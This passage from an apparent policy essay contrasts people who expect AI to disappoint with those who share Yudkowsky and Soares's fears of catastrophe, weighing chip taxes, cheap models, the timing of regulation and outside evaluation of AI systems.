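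Someone who expects disappointment would lose little from a delay, but would see no reason to make sacrifices for one. They would rather help hospitals and firms use the AI that already exists, make sellers prove that it works, and prepare for losses if data centres earn too little. A tenfold tax on chips would work against most of this by making AI more expensive to use. Cheap, widely available models would help, but someone who fears misuse wants to prevent them.

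The two groups also differ on how long governments can wait. If AI merely disappoints, a government can watch the results for a few years and correct its mistakes, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it has to act before anyone has seen the failure it is trying to prevent. Outside evaluation is one of the few measures that suit both groups, because the same tests can show whether a system is dangerous and whether it does what its makers claim.
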